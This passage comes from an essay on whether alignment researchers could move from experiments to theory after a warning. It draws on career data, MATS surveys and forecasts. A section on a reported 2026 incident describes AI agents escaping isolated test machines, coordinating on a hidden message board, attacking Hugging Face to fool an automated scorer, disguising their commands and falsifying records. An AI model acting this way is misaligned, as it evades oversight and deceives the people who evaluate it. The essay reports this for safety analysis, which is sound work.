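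An evaluator raised this concern, among others, about an early version of the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarise the review in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. They organised it for The Unjournal, a group that commissions public evaluations of research. The evaluator praised the quality of the data and the broad applicability of the method, but thought the study should have explored the benefits of pivoting more and perhaps used fields instead of journals. The evaluator also said that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain the results.

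Hill and colleagues answer some of this in the published version. The penalty remains when they sort references into 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals, and when they count citations over two, five or ten years. Slow recognition of individual papers therefore doesn't explain the penalty. But a researcher's reward may come from a later paper that clumsy early papers made possible, and counting citations to the early papers for longer wouldn't measure that.

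The measure also works less well in computing, the field closest to alignment. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so someone who cites the same conference every year can appear to have changed direction. In three small areas of computing, larger pivots were associated with slightly more hits, though the bigger areas showed the usual penalty. Alignment theorists also publish some work on web forums, which a database of journal articles mostly misses.

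Hits are also defined by rank. To reach the top 5%, a newcomer has to beat people who have spent their careers on the subject, and alignment theory has very few of them. When only a handful of people are working on a problem, a newcomer could be the first to try an obvious idea. This argument has limits, because the penalty still appeared in COVID-19 research, where nobody was a specialist at the start of 2020 but researchers from neighbouring subjects had a head start. Alignment theory's neighbouring subjects include complexity theory and economics, from which UK AISI has been recruiting, and many of those researchers would have less to learn than an experimenter would.

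### Paying scientists to move, and making room for them

Money can persuade scientists to change topic, but Kyle Myers found in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) that even a small change takes a substantial amount. He based his estimate on cases in which the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, set aside grants for a particular topic and invited applications. However, more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants, and Myers thought this might more than make up for the extra cost.

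Medical researchers could usually turn down a targeted grant and apply for an ordinary one. After a convincing warning, alignment funders might stop paying for the old kind of work, which would make switching more attractive without any increase in grants. Funders would have less influence over researchers at AI companies, who could stay where they were. Myers studied fairly small changes of direction, and a funder who wanted experimenters to become mathematicians would presumably have to pay more.

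Newcomers can do very well when a field has room for them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened to research fields after the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field. Other people published about 8% more, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. These scientists drew on different earlier research, and many were new to the field.

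This can be consistent with the pivot penalty, because the penalty is an average over everyone who moves, whereas these people chose when to enter and presumably had something to contribute. They were also mostly life scientists moving between parts of the life sciences. The researchers suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person was alive. A small theoretical community built around a few founders could discourage newcomers in the same way, even if it badly needed them.

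The result also raises doubts about who would bring new ideas to alignment research if its main approach failed. After a star life scientist died, the new ideas came largely from outside the star's circle, and the star's closest collaborators contributed less. The comparison is loose, because a leader's death is different from a method's failure. But if alignment followed the same pattern, the most useful newcomers might be people who had never belonged to the talent pool.

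### American physicists in the Second World War

The mobilisation of American physicists for radar is a much more encouraging case. In September 1940, a British delegation brought the United States a cavity magnetron, a device that produced short radio waves at far higher power than any American device could. Short waves allowed radar sets to be small enough for aircraft. That autumn, the US government set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop these sets, and staffed it largely with nuclear physicists. Its director, Lee DuBridge, had built a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles with a magnet and a rapidly alternating voltage.

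Few of these physicists had worked on radar, but they already knew much of what they needed. Cyclotron builders had experience with powerful radio equipment, vacuum systems and magnets. People who counted nuclear particles had learned to build electronics that could handle very short pulses, and radar needed such electronics to time echoes. The theorist Julian Schwinger, who had studied how particles scatter off nuclei, used similar mathematics to work out how microwaves behave when they meet an obstacle inside a metal pipe.

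In early January 1941, about two months after work began, a radar set on the laboratory's roof picked up echoes from buildings across the river. By February, the physicists could detect an aircraft. Equipment that soldiers could rely on took much longer. The laboratory demonstrated automatic tracking for anti-aircraft guns in the spring of 1941, but the resulting radar, the SCR-584, was not used in combat until early 1944. At its wartime peak, the laboratory employed almost 4,000 people.

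The atomic bomb took about as long. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in the spring of 1943, and its scientists tested a bomb in July 1945. Many of them had to learn about explosives and metallurgy, but the central problem was in nuclear physics, which the leading scientists already knew well. Scientists had also been studying uranium for several years before the laboratory opened.

So talented people can move to an urgent problem and get early results within months, if their skills fit and a government pays for everything. But these examples are famous successes that involved some of the best physicists of their generation. The radar researchers also started with a working magnetron and could test in an afternoon whether a new set detected an aeroplane. Alignment experimenters who moved into theory after a warning might have as much money and urgency, but they would first have to find an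 approach worth developing, and they could not safely test it on the systems it was meant for.

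## Career moves of alignment researchers and teams

The evidence on how alignment researchers change direction comes from surveys of former fellows and the careers of a few well-known people, since the field has had nothing like the wartime mobilisation of physicists. The surveys suggest that most people who train in alignment stay in it, but none records whether anyone has moved from experiments to theory. A few prominent researchers did make that move, but all of them had studied theory or philosophy before they ran an alignment experiment.

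### Where former fellows work

In its advertisement for autumn 2026, MATS counts 527 alumni and reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. A year earlier, MATS gave the same percentage for the same group, and said it included more than 200 people at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and UK AISI. The repeated 80% may come from a single count. In a notice for summer 2026, MATS applied the percentage loosely to alumni in general, which would include people who had finished only months before.

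High retention helps the hedge, because people who have left the field are harder to call on. But "AI safety or security" covers experiments, theory, policy and computer security, so someone who left interpretability for agent foundations would count the same as someone who never moved.

In spring and summer 2024, 36 MATS fellows stayed on for a four-month extension, and 18 of them responded to a follow-up about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three had no job. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, and four were pursuing a doctorate. Almost all of the 16 who answered an earlier survey had hoped to join an existing safety organisation rather than work independently. MATS found no clear case of anyone who aimed for a leading AI company and got in.

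Independent researchers and doctoral students can change topic more easily than employees can, so they might be unusually free to respond to a warning. They also have little money or job security. Most of those considering independent research worried about its stability. A minority of the MATS fellows were considering alternatives, including earning money to donate, working on other causes, and the question of whether alignment is unsolvable. MATS's list of alternatives does not include a switch to theory, though many fellows were unsure which research agendas were most promising.

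In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni from all its cohorts, and 123 of about 450 (27%) responded. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond. If 95% of respondents worked in AI safety but only 70% of the other alumni did, the share across all alumni would be 77%.

The detailed results are hard to interpret. MATS breaks down 106 of the responses by cohort, and together the percentages put about 95% of people at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap a great deal or someone coded the answers wrongly. MATS's summary gives a lower range for AI safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more depending on the cohort.

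In the same survey, the most common answer to how the programme had helped was better research or technical skill, which 32 people gave. Thirty named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered most, which is true only if the last three answers are added together. The distinction between skills and credentials or connections matters for the hedge because a reference from an interpretability researcher helps someone get another interpretability job but does little to prepare them for theory.

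MATS could easily find out how often people switch to a different kind of work. Applicants already state which research tracks interest them, so asking in the alumni survey what kind of work people do now would allow a comparison. Until someone asks, nobody can estimate the share of alignment researchers who switch, even in ordinary times.

### What the empirical track selects for

The same MATS analysis shows how the programme chose its fellows for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places. In the empirical track, language models graded each applicant's materials against a set of criteria, and MATS combined the grades as follows:

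score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics therefore makes up 0.35 × 0.20, or 7%, of the score. MATS also multiplies the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects she applied for, by 0.85 if adjacent, and by 0.60 if distant.

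Suppose a mathematician whose research is distant from the project gets 9 out of 10 for research, 10 for mathematics, 4 for machine-learning engineering, 5 for software engineering and 7 for soft skills. Her overall score is 5.7. An engineer with directly relevant experience who gets 7 for research, 4 for mathematics, 8 for each kind of engineering and 7 for soft skills has an overall score of 7.1. About 600 applicants with the highest scores went on to apply to particular mentors, and the engineer would have been much more likely to be among them.

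This is a sensible way to choose people for experiments, and the mathematician could apply to the theory track instead. But it probably leaves the empirical track with fewer potential theorists than its applicant pool had. Earlier cohorts may differ, because individual mentors ran their own selection until 2026.

### Ten documented moves

The careers of four researchers provide ten moves with reasonably clear dates and directions.

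| Researcher and earlier training | Date | Move | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, doctorate in statistical learning theory | 2017 | Theory to experiments at OpenAI | More practical |
| Christiano | January 2021 | OpenAI to theory, then ARC | Harder problems |
| Christiano | By January 2025 | ARC to testing models for the US government | More practical |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Joined the OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversight, outside research |
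| Jacob Hilton, doctorate in set theory | After 2016 | Pure mathematics to experiments at OpenAI | More practical |
| Hilton | Probably between late 2022 and 2024 | OpenAI to theory at ARC | Harder problems |
| Richard Ngo, degrees in computer science, philosophy and machine learning | About 2020 | Experiments at DeepMind to a philosophy doctorate | Harder problems |
| Ngo | 2021 | Philosophy to governance at OpenAI | Outside technical research |
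| Ngo | November 2024 | OpenAI to independent theory and governance research | Harder problems |
| Yoshua Bengio, decades of deep-learning research | 2023 | Mainstream AI to safety research | Harder problems |

Half of the moves were towards harder problems, but only three were directly from empirical alignment work to theoretical or conceptual work. Christiano moved in 2021, Hilton when he joined ARC, and Ngo when he left DeepMind for philosophy.

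These people are easy to study because they are well known, which also makes them a poor guide to the average experimenter. An unknown researcher who tried theory for six months, got nowhere and went back to experiments would leave almost no public trace. There is also no comparison group, so the switching rate is unknown. Three moves to theory would be a rate of 3% among 100 people with similar training at the same companies, but 30% among ten.

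### Christiano's return to theory

Christiano told TIME that his comparative advantage was "definitely doing theoretical research". But he spent four years on experiments, largely because hardly anyone had developed empirical alignment research and he could help start it at OpenAI. His first project there taught simulated robots and game-playing systems goals that people could judge but not define precisely. His team then adapted the method to language models.

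In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, Christiano explained that he had always expected to return to theory eventually. He would probably have left sooner if a colleague's departure had not made him manager of the alignment team. This detail is small but worrying because the hedge depends mainly on research leads, who are the hardest people for their teams to lose.

In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021), Christiano wrote that he had left OpenAI at the end of January. By late April he had taken some time off and, working alone, set up a nonprofit and done some theoretical research. He needed almost no retraining because he was returning to work he already knew how to do.

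His earlier move in the other direction was also fairly short. In *AMA*, he recalls that three to six months of teaching himself machine learning was useful for getting started in alignment. His theoretical training, by contrast, took years. He was already trying to prove small new theorems in computer science as an undergraduate, and he then did a doctorate. If his case is typical, it's easier to turn theorists into experimenters than the reverse.

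His advice to junior researchers reflects both halves of his career. He recommends a fairly deep understanding of machine learning, some practice at running experiments, and experience proving things or designing algorithms. But he thinks most people should concentrate on what they want to achieve and pick up neighbouring subjects when they need them. On this advice, someone who wanted to do theory in a hard world would start with theory and spend a few months on machine learning, rather than spending five years on experiments first.

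Christiano later moved from theory to evaluating advanced models for the US government, and according to MATS's *Paul Christiano* he no longer runs ARC. A pivot towards harder problems can therefore be temporary, so a count of people who have switched is more informative if it includes how long they stayed.

### Hilton and Ngo

Hilton had the most mathematical background of the four. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jacob Haim Hilton* lists his 2016 dissertation as *Combinatorics of countable ordinal topologies*, a subject with no obvious connection to language models. After his experimental work at OpenAI, he moved to ARC, where he is now executive director and a researcher, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*.

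Hilton's publications suggest roughly when he moved. In 2022, he posted a curriculum on the deep learning behind language-model alignment. That October, he and two colleagues shared a paper on what happens when a system pursues a learned reward too hard. By 2024 his subjects had changed. Among the papers listed for that year in the bibliography *Jacob Hilton*, one is about a mathematical law for "heuristic estimators", which produce reasonable estimates without a full proof, and another is about estimating the probability of outputs that a language model would almost never produce in testing.

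The paper on rare outputs is a good example of what an empirical background might add. It concerns a safety problem in real language models that ordinary testing handles badly. A set theorist who came straight to ARC might have worked on the same problem, but Hilton already knew how such models behave and how researchers train them. His list for 2024 also includes an experimental-sounding paper on getting past defences that monitor a model's internal activity, so he had not given up experimental work.

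Of the researchers here, Ngo comes closest to having retrained. He studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and took a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, according to 80,000 Hours, but he had no doctorate when he joined DeepMind as a research engineer. There he worked on early human-feedback experiments, mostly with simulated robots and mazes. He told the podcast Manifold that people in the field were more confused than he had expected about basic questions, such as what general AI means and why anyone should think it might cause a catastrophe. He left DeepMind before he had another job offer, to spend a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning.

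Empirical work can push someone towards conceptual questions by showing how little the people around them have settled. The hedge needs more people to react that way. But Ngo already had a philosophy degree, and he describes himself as having moved back and forth between the two subjects since he arrived at Oxford. A colleague without that background might have noticed the same confusion and returned to empirical work.

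Employers also affected what Ngo could do. He thinks it would have been hard to find an unusual role at DeepMind, which at the time cared a lot about academic credentials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contacted him on Facebook, and OpenAI then hired him as an in-house futurist with a lot of intellectual freedom. He doubts the job would have existed without Altman's personal interest. The job was governance work, so his departure in 2024 is not a case of an experimenter leaving OpenAI for theory, although someone who saw only a list of his employers might think so.

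According to MATS's *Richard Ngo*, he has since worked as an independent researcher on how smaller agents combine to form larger ones. He spends most of his time on a mathematical theory of this, which he wants to apply at every scale, from parts of a mind to groups of minds. One of his test cases is a puzzle about an agent that must choose between five and ten dollars.

Suppose an agent choosing between five dollars and ten knows its own program and can prove that it will take the five. The statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is then vacuously true, because the agent won't take the ten. An agent that acts on such statements could take the five because it has proved that the ten is worthless, and the proof is sound only because it takes the five. Ngo considers a version in which one part of the agent works out the value of taking five dollars and another part works out the value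 of taking ten. The agent solves the problem if the two parts reason about each other in the right way, and he wants a theory of what that way is.

If Ngo finds one, he wants to look for the same patterns inside neural networks and use them to predict what a model will do and detect when it is lying. Those later steps are interpretability research. One reader of his plan expected current networks to be too messy for such neat structures. In reply to general doubts about usefulness, Ngo said he would pursue the theory even if the later steps failed, because he thinks fundamental knowledge tends to be valuable.

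### Whether the experiments made them theorists

The three people who moved directly from empirical alignment to theoretical or conceptual work learned to do it at university rather than by running experiments. Christiano and Hilton had doctorates in theoretical subjects, and Ngo had studied philosophy and then went back to university for more of it. Their careers don't support the idea that empirical work creates theoretical ability.

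Three people with earlier theoretical training are too few to rule out that many people make this move without it. If a share p of those who make the move lack such training, the chance that three people picked at random would all have it is (1 − p)³, which is about 13% when p is 50% and still about 5% when p is 63%. These three were also not picked at random. Theory groups ask applicants for a strong background in the subject, so experimenters without one may have been turned away or never applied.

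The years of empirical work may still have been useful. Hilton and Ngo learned how people train models and which questions the field had neglected. Christiano gained contacts. He told TIME that his good relationships with people at OpenAI and Anthropic made it particularly easy for ARC to begin testing models for the two companies, though he thought they would have wanted the tests anyway.

Empirical organisations also employed people with theoretical training when there was little theoretical work to hire them for. ARC did not exist until 2021, and when Hilton joined it, he was already familiar with alignment and convinced that it mattered. Empirical teams may therefore be a useful place to find theorists even if empirical work doesn't train any. In that case, the size of the hedge depends on how many people on those teams already know the relevant mathematics or philosophy, probably far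 fewer than the 600 or so full-time staff in the 2025 tally.

Researchers' beliefs could also make them less likely to move to harder problems. In *AMA*, Christiano observed that people with a more experimental bent tend to be more optimistic about how well improvised alignment methods will work and how much people will be able to check. They may have become optimistic because their experiments went well, or chosen experiments because they were optimistic. Either way, a warning would have to overcome views that many of them share with their colleagues.

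### Bengio's response to ChatGPT

Bengio is the clearest example of a scientist whose alarm led him to change direction. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to develop modern deep learning, and did not come from alignment research. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, and he took up a new scientific direction in 2023. In March 2025, Mila (2025), the Montreal institute he founded, announced that he would step down as its scientific director, partly to spend more time on safety research. That June he launched LawZero (2025), a nonprofit with more than 15 researchers.

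LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, which would learn to make honest predictions about the world without having goals of its own. He hopes people could use it to check the behaviour of AI systems that do act. This would change how AI works more fundamentally than most alignment experiments try to, though building it still requires a lot of machine learning. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that by January 2026 he was much more optimistic and very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. Three years earlier, he told Goldman, he had felt desperate and had no idea how to fix the problem. He admits that few others who work on catastrophic risks share his optimism, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works for very capable systems.

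One of the world's best AI researchers needed about half a year to accept the news, and about three years to reach an approach he believed in. He also had advantages that few experimenters have, including a secure professorship, an institute he had founded and wealthy funders.

Bengio thinks he had resisted the conclusion before that. He told Goldman that people avoid thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are, and that he had done this with his own research until he thought about whether his children would have a future. Wentworth's account of Carol describes much the same habit. Bengio's case suggests that a person can break it, but he did so because he was worried about his family, not because of a technical argument.

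Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and saw the same evidence. Hinton, like Bengio, became increasingly worried. LeCun did not, and has said he doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. Three people make a tiny comparison group, but all of them were about as well placed as anyone to understand ChatGPT. If they could disagree about what it meant, a warning that seems decisive to one experimenter may not persuade a close colleague.

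Bengio's case also illustrates the other version of the hedge, in which findings transfer instead of people. Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero* that he created the organisation in response to evidence that advanced models were showing deception, cheating, self-preservation and other dangerous behaviours. Much of that evidence came from tests at AI companies and other safety groups. This work mattered even if the testers never became theorists, because it helped bring in someone who had spent his career elsewhere.

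### Teams that changed direction

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was making basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks down the activity inside a language model into many separate features, ideally ones that people can recognise. The company had released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders in July 2024. The team then tested whether the features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request unlike those used in training, and found that a much simpler statistical method did better.

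This is encouraging evidence that experimenters can abandon work they have invested heavily in. It also fits the chess studies, in which players dropped a familiar move once it visibly failed. But the team had a simple rival method and a clear score for comparing the two, and a hard world might provide neither. The team also moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and towards methods that help with specific safety tasks, so the failure of one experimental method led it to other experimental methods.

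In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of its own alignment research, which it thought was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI had some of the most experienced theorists in the field and was already convinced that alignment was very difficult. Its move is an awkward precedent for the hedge, because theory would gain little if others who reach that conviction decide to try to stop dangerous AI from being built, as Alice did when she moved into governance.

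ARC moved from theory to empirical work, the opposite of the move the hedge depends on. It began as a theory group, then started a project to test whether AI models had dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, that project became METR, a separate organisation. Companies wanted the tests, and a theory group with good contacts could set them up. There seems to be no equally clear example of an experimental alignment team becoming a theory group.

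Many people left OpenAI because of the company, not their research methods. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's statement in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of general AI had left. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's research on aligning superhuman AI, had left by then, and Leike complained publicly that products were taking priority over safety. Ngo wrote in his resignation message that he found it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

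These departures show that researchers will leave well-known companies when they lose confidence in them, even though they may give up a lot of money. This is reason to doubt that pay would keep most people in place after a warning. But changing employers is much easier than changing methods, since an experimenter can do similar work elsewhere within weeks. Some of those who left were not technical researchers. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for general AI, left in October 2024, as Meyer (2024) reported that month in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. He said he would work on AI policy for the rest of his career, and the company absorbed his team into others, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*.

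The AI incidents of 2026 have alarmed many people, but the field has not agreed that they prove alignment is hard, so nobody has yet seen how its experimenters would respond to a warning they all believed. OpenAI did bring back one theorist, Christiano, that September, as AI leaders were warning that progress was outpacing safety (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation made him a full member of its board, a non-voting observer on the company's board, and a member of the committee that oversees safety and security. He said that alignment remained a difficult technical problem and that the committee's work was more important than ever. His new job is to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, while others do the research.

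## Whether a warning would leave time to retrain

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two months after an incident that many people in AI safety took as a warning. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The tests ran on isolated virtual computers with no internet access, but the models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

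The hedge depends on what the warning is about. Evidence that AI agents are dangerous gives companies a reason to guard them better. It gives an empirical researcher a reason to retrain only if it also suggests that trial and error won't align the agents.

### How people read the Hugging Face attack

Cotra helped investigate the incident. She and two others spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

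In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she had imagined a few separate escapes. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been sharing an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had also assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tests, but they already had a general way to get those. Most of those involved attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators had, an agent appeared to run one command while really running another.

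To Cotra, this felt like more than half of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the cases she knew of from six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she finds it plausible that they could then gradually gain control of the company and its later models. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes this as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony if a human had committed them.

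Others saw a more ordinary failure. In Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), Dan Shipper, the media company's chief executive, says the story of scheming agents misses the point, because OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent and tested it without safeguards against hacking. The newsletter compares such attacks to leaks rather than heists. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) classes the incident as an accidental cyberattack, and understands how a company could miss a tiny fraction of its agents leaving each other messages in filenames. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to saying that the agents "wanted" anything, since their behaviour, however sophisticated, doesn't require feelings.

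The economist Tyler Cowen apparently took the limited damage as a reason to worry less. Scott Alexander replies in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain.

### Evidence that would separate the two worlds

The Hugging Face attack was visible and survivable, as failures must be for trial and error to work. OpenAI found that its training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the company can stop rewarding cheating and give agents an acceptable way to give up, the behaviour might largely disappear. An experimenter who believes this should continue her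 experiments.

Someone who expects a hard world can point out that OpenAI might easily have missed this warning. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. The agents were also experimenting with ways to falsify their own records to deceive an automated scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have deceived human investigators if they had tried. She therefore isn't sure that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late.

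Later incidents haven't settled the matter. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three organisations during Anthropic's misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This could be grounds for pessimism, since the problem survived two months of urgent attention, or for optimism, since OpenAI caught it before release.

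Answering METR's proposed questions would help more than another list of incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's fixes would reliably deal with the cause. If a company changed the responsible training and the behaviour stayed away in more capable models, even in unfamiliar situations, that would be evidence for an easy world. If the behaviour came back after each fix in a form that was harder to detect, that would be evidence for a hard one. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and checking later models would take longer.

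Researchers could also try to produce a warning on purpose. People who expect alignment to be hard could predict what they will see in current models, for example that training against deception will teach a model to hide it. They could agree with sceptics beforehand on which result would change either side's mind. Without this agreement, each side can call almost any incident predictable, and they learn little about the hard problems from steady progress on easy ones.

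So far, the main responses to the attack have concerned safeguards and the speed of AI development. Astral Codex Ten reports that Altman called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused some training. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought the letter did too little and came too late. None of these responses requires an experimenter to become a theorist, and people convinced of the danger may prefer to work on monitoring or, like MIRI, on policy.

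### Retraining times and forecasts

Cotra estimated in 2021 that a software engineer could retrain for alignment experiments in 6 to 12 months, while Wentworth thinks the hardest problems require years of technical study. Forecasts of how much time is available differ by more than twenty years, so it is unclear whether that would be enough time to retrain.

AI companies expect the fastest progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a company target rather than an independent forecast. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

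Many outside forecasters expect a longer wait, though they are predicting different things. In July 2026, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a more demanding standard, AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert's date is 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

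The table shows how much time an experimenter would have left for research before each of these dates if she started retraining in October 2026 and took one year or five to finish.

| Deadline | Time from October 2026 | Left after one year of retraining | Left after five years of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | 1.4 years | 5 months | None |
| End of 2028 (Clark's 60%) | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | None |
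| October 2032 (Metaculus) | 6 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | About 23 years | About 22 years | About 18 years |

These aren't really deadlines for alignment, because an automated researcher could arrive well before a system that people can't control, and might do some of the alignment research itself. But each year spent waiting for a warning takes a year off every figure in the table. A warning in 2029 would leave no time to retrain in the first two rows.

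Cotra expects agents to be able to run a hidden operation even sooner, by about February 2027. By her most optimistic estimate, someone who began retraining as an engineer the day her report came out would only just have finished by then. She doesn't expect a takeover that soon, so there would still be work to do, but agents might by then be able to hide the evidence that other people are waiting for.

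A warning could also give people more time to retrain if it persuaded the world to slow AI development. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes several plans considered by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one, a single leading company pauses for one to six months and does as much alignment research as it can, which is too short even for most engineers to retrain. In another, the leading countries agree to slow down together and reach superintelligence within a decade or two, which is long enough to train a mathematician. Alexander thinks that taking one company out of the race would slow progress by less than 10%, and that an international agreement would take a long time to organise. The case for retraining in mathematics after a warning is therefore much stronger if governments also believe the warning.

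### Work that more people cannot speed up

Even people who retrain in time may start too late to finish some of the work. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares imagines that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

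In the earlier example, 100 experimenters supply 150 specialist-years of theory in three years. Each of the four long pieces would still need at least another 22 years, even though that total sounds like more than enough to finish them. The experimenters could give valuable help with the 900 person-years of divisible work, but a necessary part of the solution would still be missing.

Soares thinks observing how existing models behave is among the easiest alignment work to divide, because many people can make observations at once. He expects theory to be more sequential, because people may need the right concepts before they can make progress. In the worst case, a generation has to grow up with a half-finished theory before someone understands it well enough to see what is wrong while still being young enough to think of something better. He sees this pattern in the history of mathematics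 and quantum physics. If he is right, the hedge moves researchers to work where adding people helps much less.

The numbers are invented, and Soares says his real view is more complicated. One commenter objected that his examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, whereas countries have sped up engineering enormously in wartime. Another replied that such efforts work only once someone knows how to do the thing at all, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage. The wartime radar project supports both points, since it moved quickly but started from a working magnetron.

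Another commenter thought that people might not need a complete theory. They could develop methods good enough for the next AI system, then use that system to help develop methods for the one after. This would work as long as the methods stayed ahead of the systems. In a hard world, one of the methods might seem to work when it doesn't, and people would then rely on a misaligned system to design the next one.

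AI could shorten sequential work by thinking faster than people. A system that reasoned as well as a theorist but ten times as fast could finish a 25-year piece of work in two and a half years, if the work were all reasoning. Running thousands of copies at normal speed wouldn't have the same effect, because its steps must be done in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers this limit in technological progress generally. If the limit is strict enough, even fully automated research might not lead to explosive growth, although AI systems could also develop better research taste much faster than people can. A strict limit on AI progress would give a retrained theorist longer to work.

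### What AI research agents can do

AI agents can already do some of the experimenters' current work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of ten known problems, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and complying with requests disguised to get past safeguards. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model, and shared the results.

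Several tests measured each problem. For a test with a maximum score of 1, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They then combined the tests using a geometric mean, which favors methods that do reasonably well on all of them. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on one test and 0.1 on another scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. A method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero overall.

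The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in model use, not counting the computers used for training. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, which comes to $1,200 at their rate of pay.

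Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts and was probably partly due to luck. A fairer test of human guidance compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same human research, so the result doesn't show that they could have managed without it. In a single trial, removing the survey of earlier work reduced the agents' improvement from about 29% of the possible maximum to 21%.

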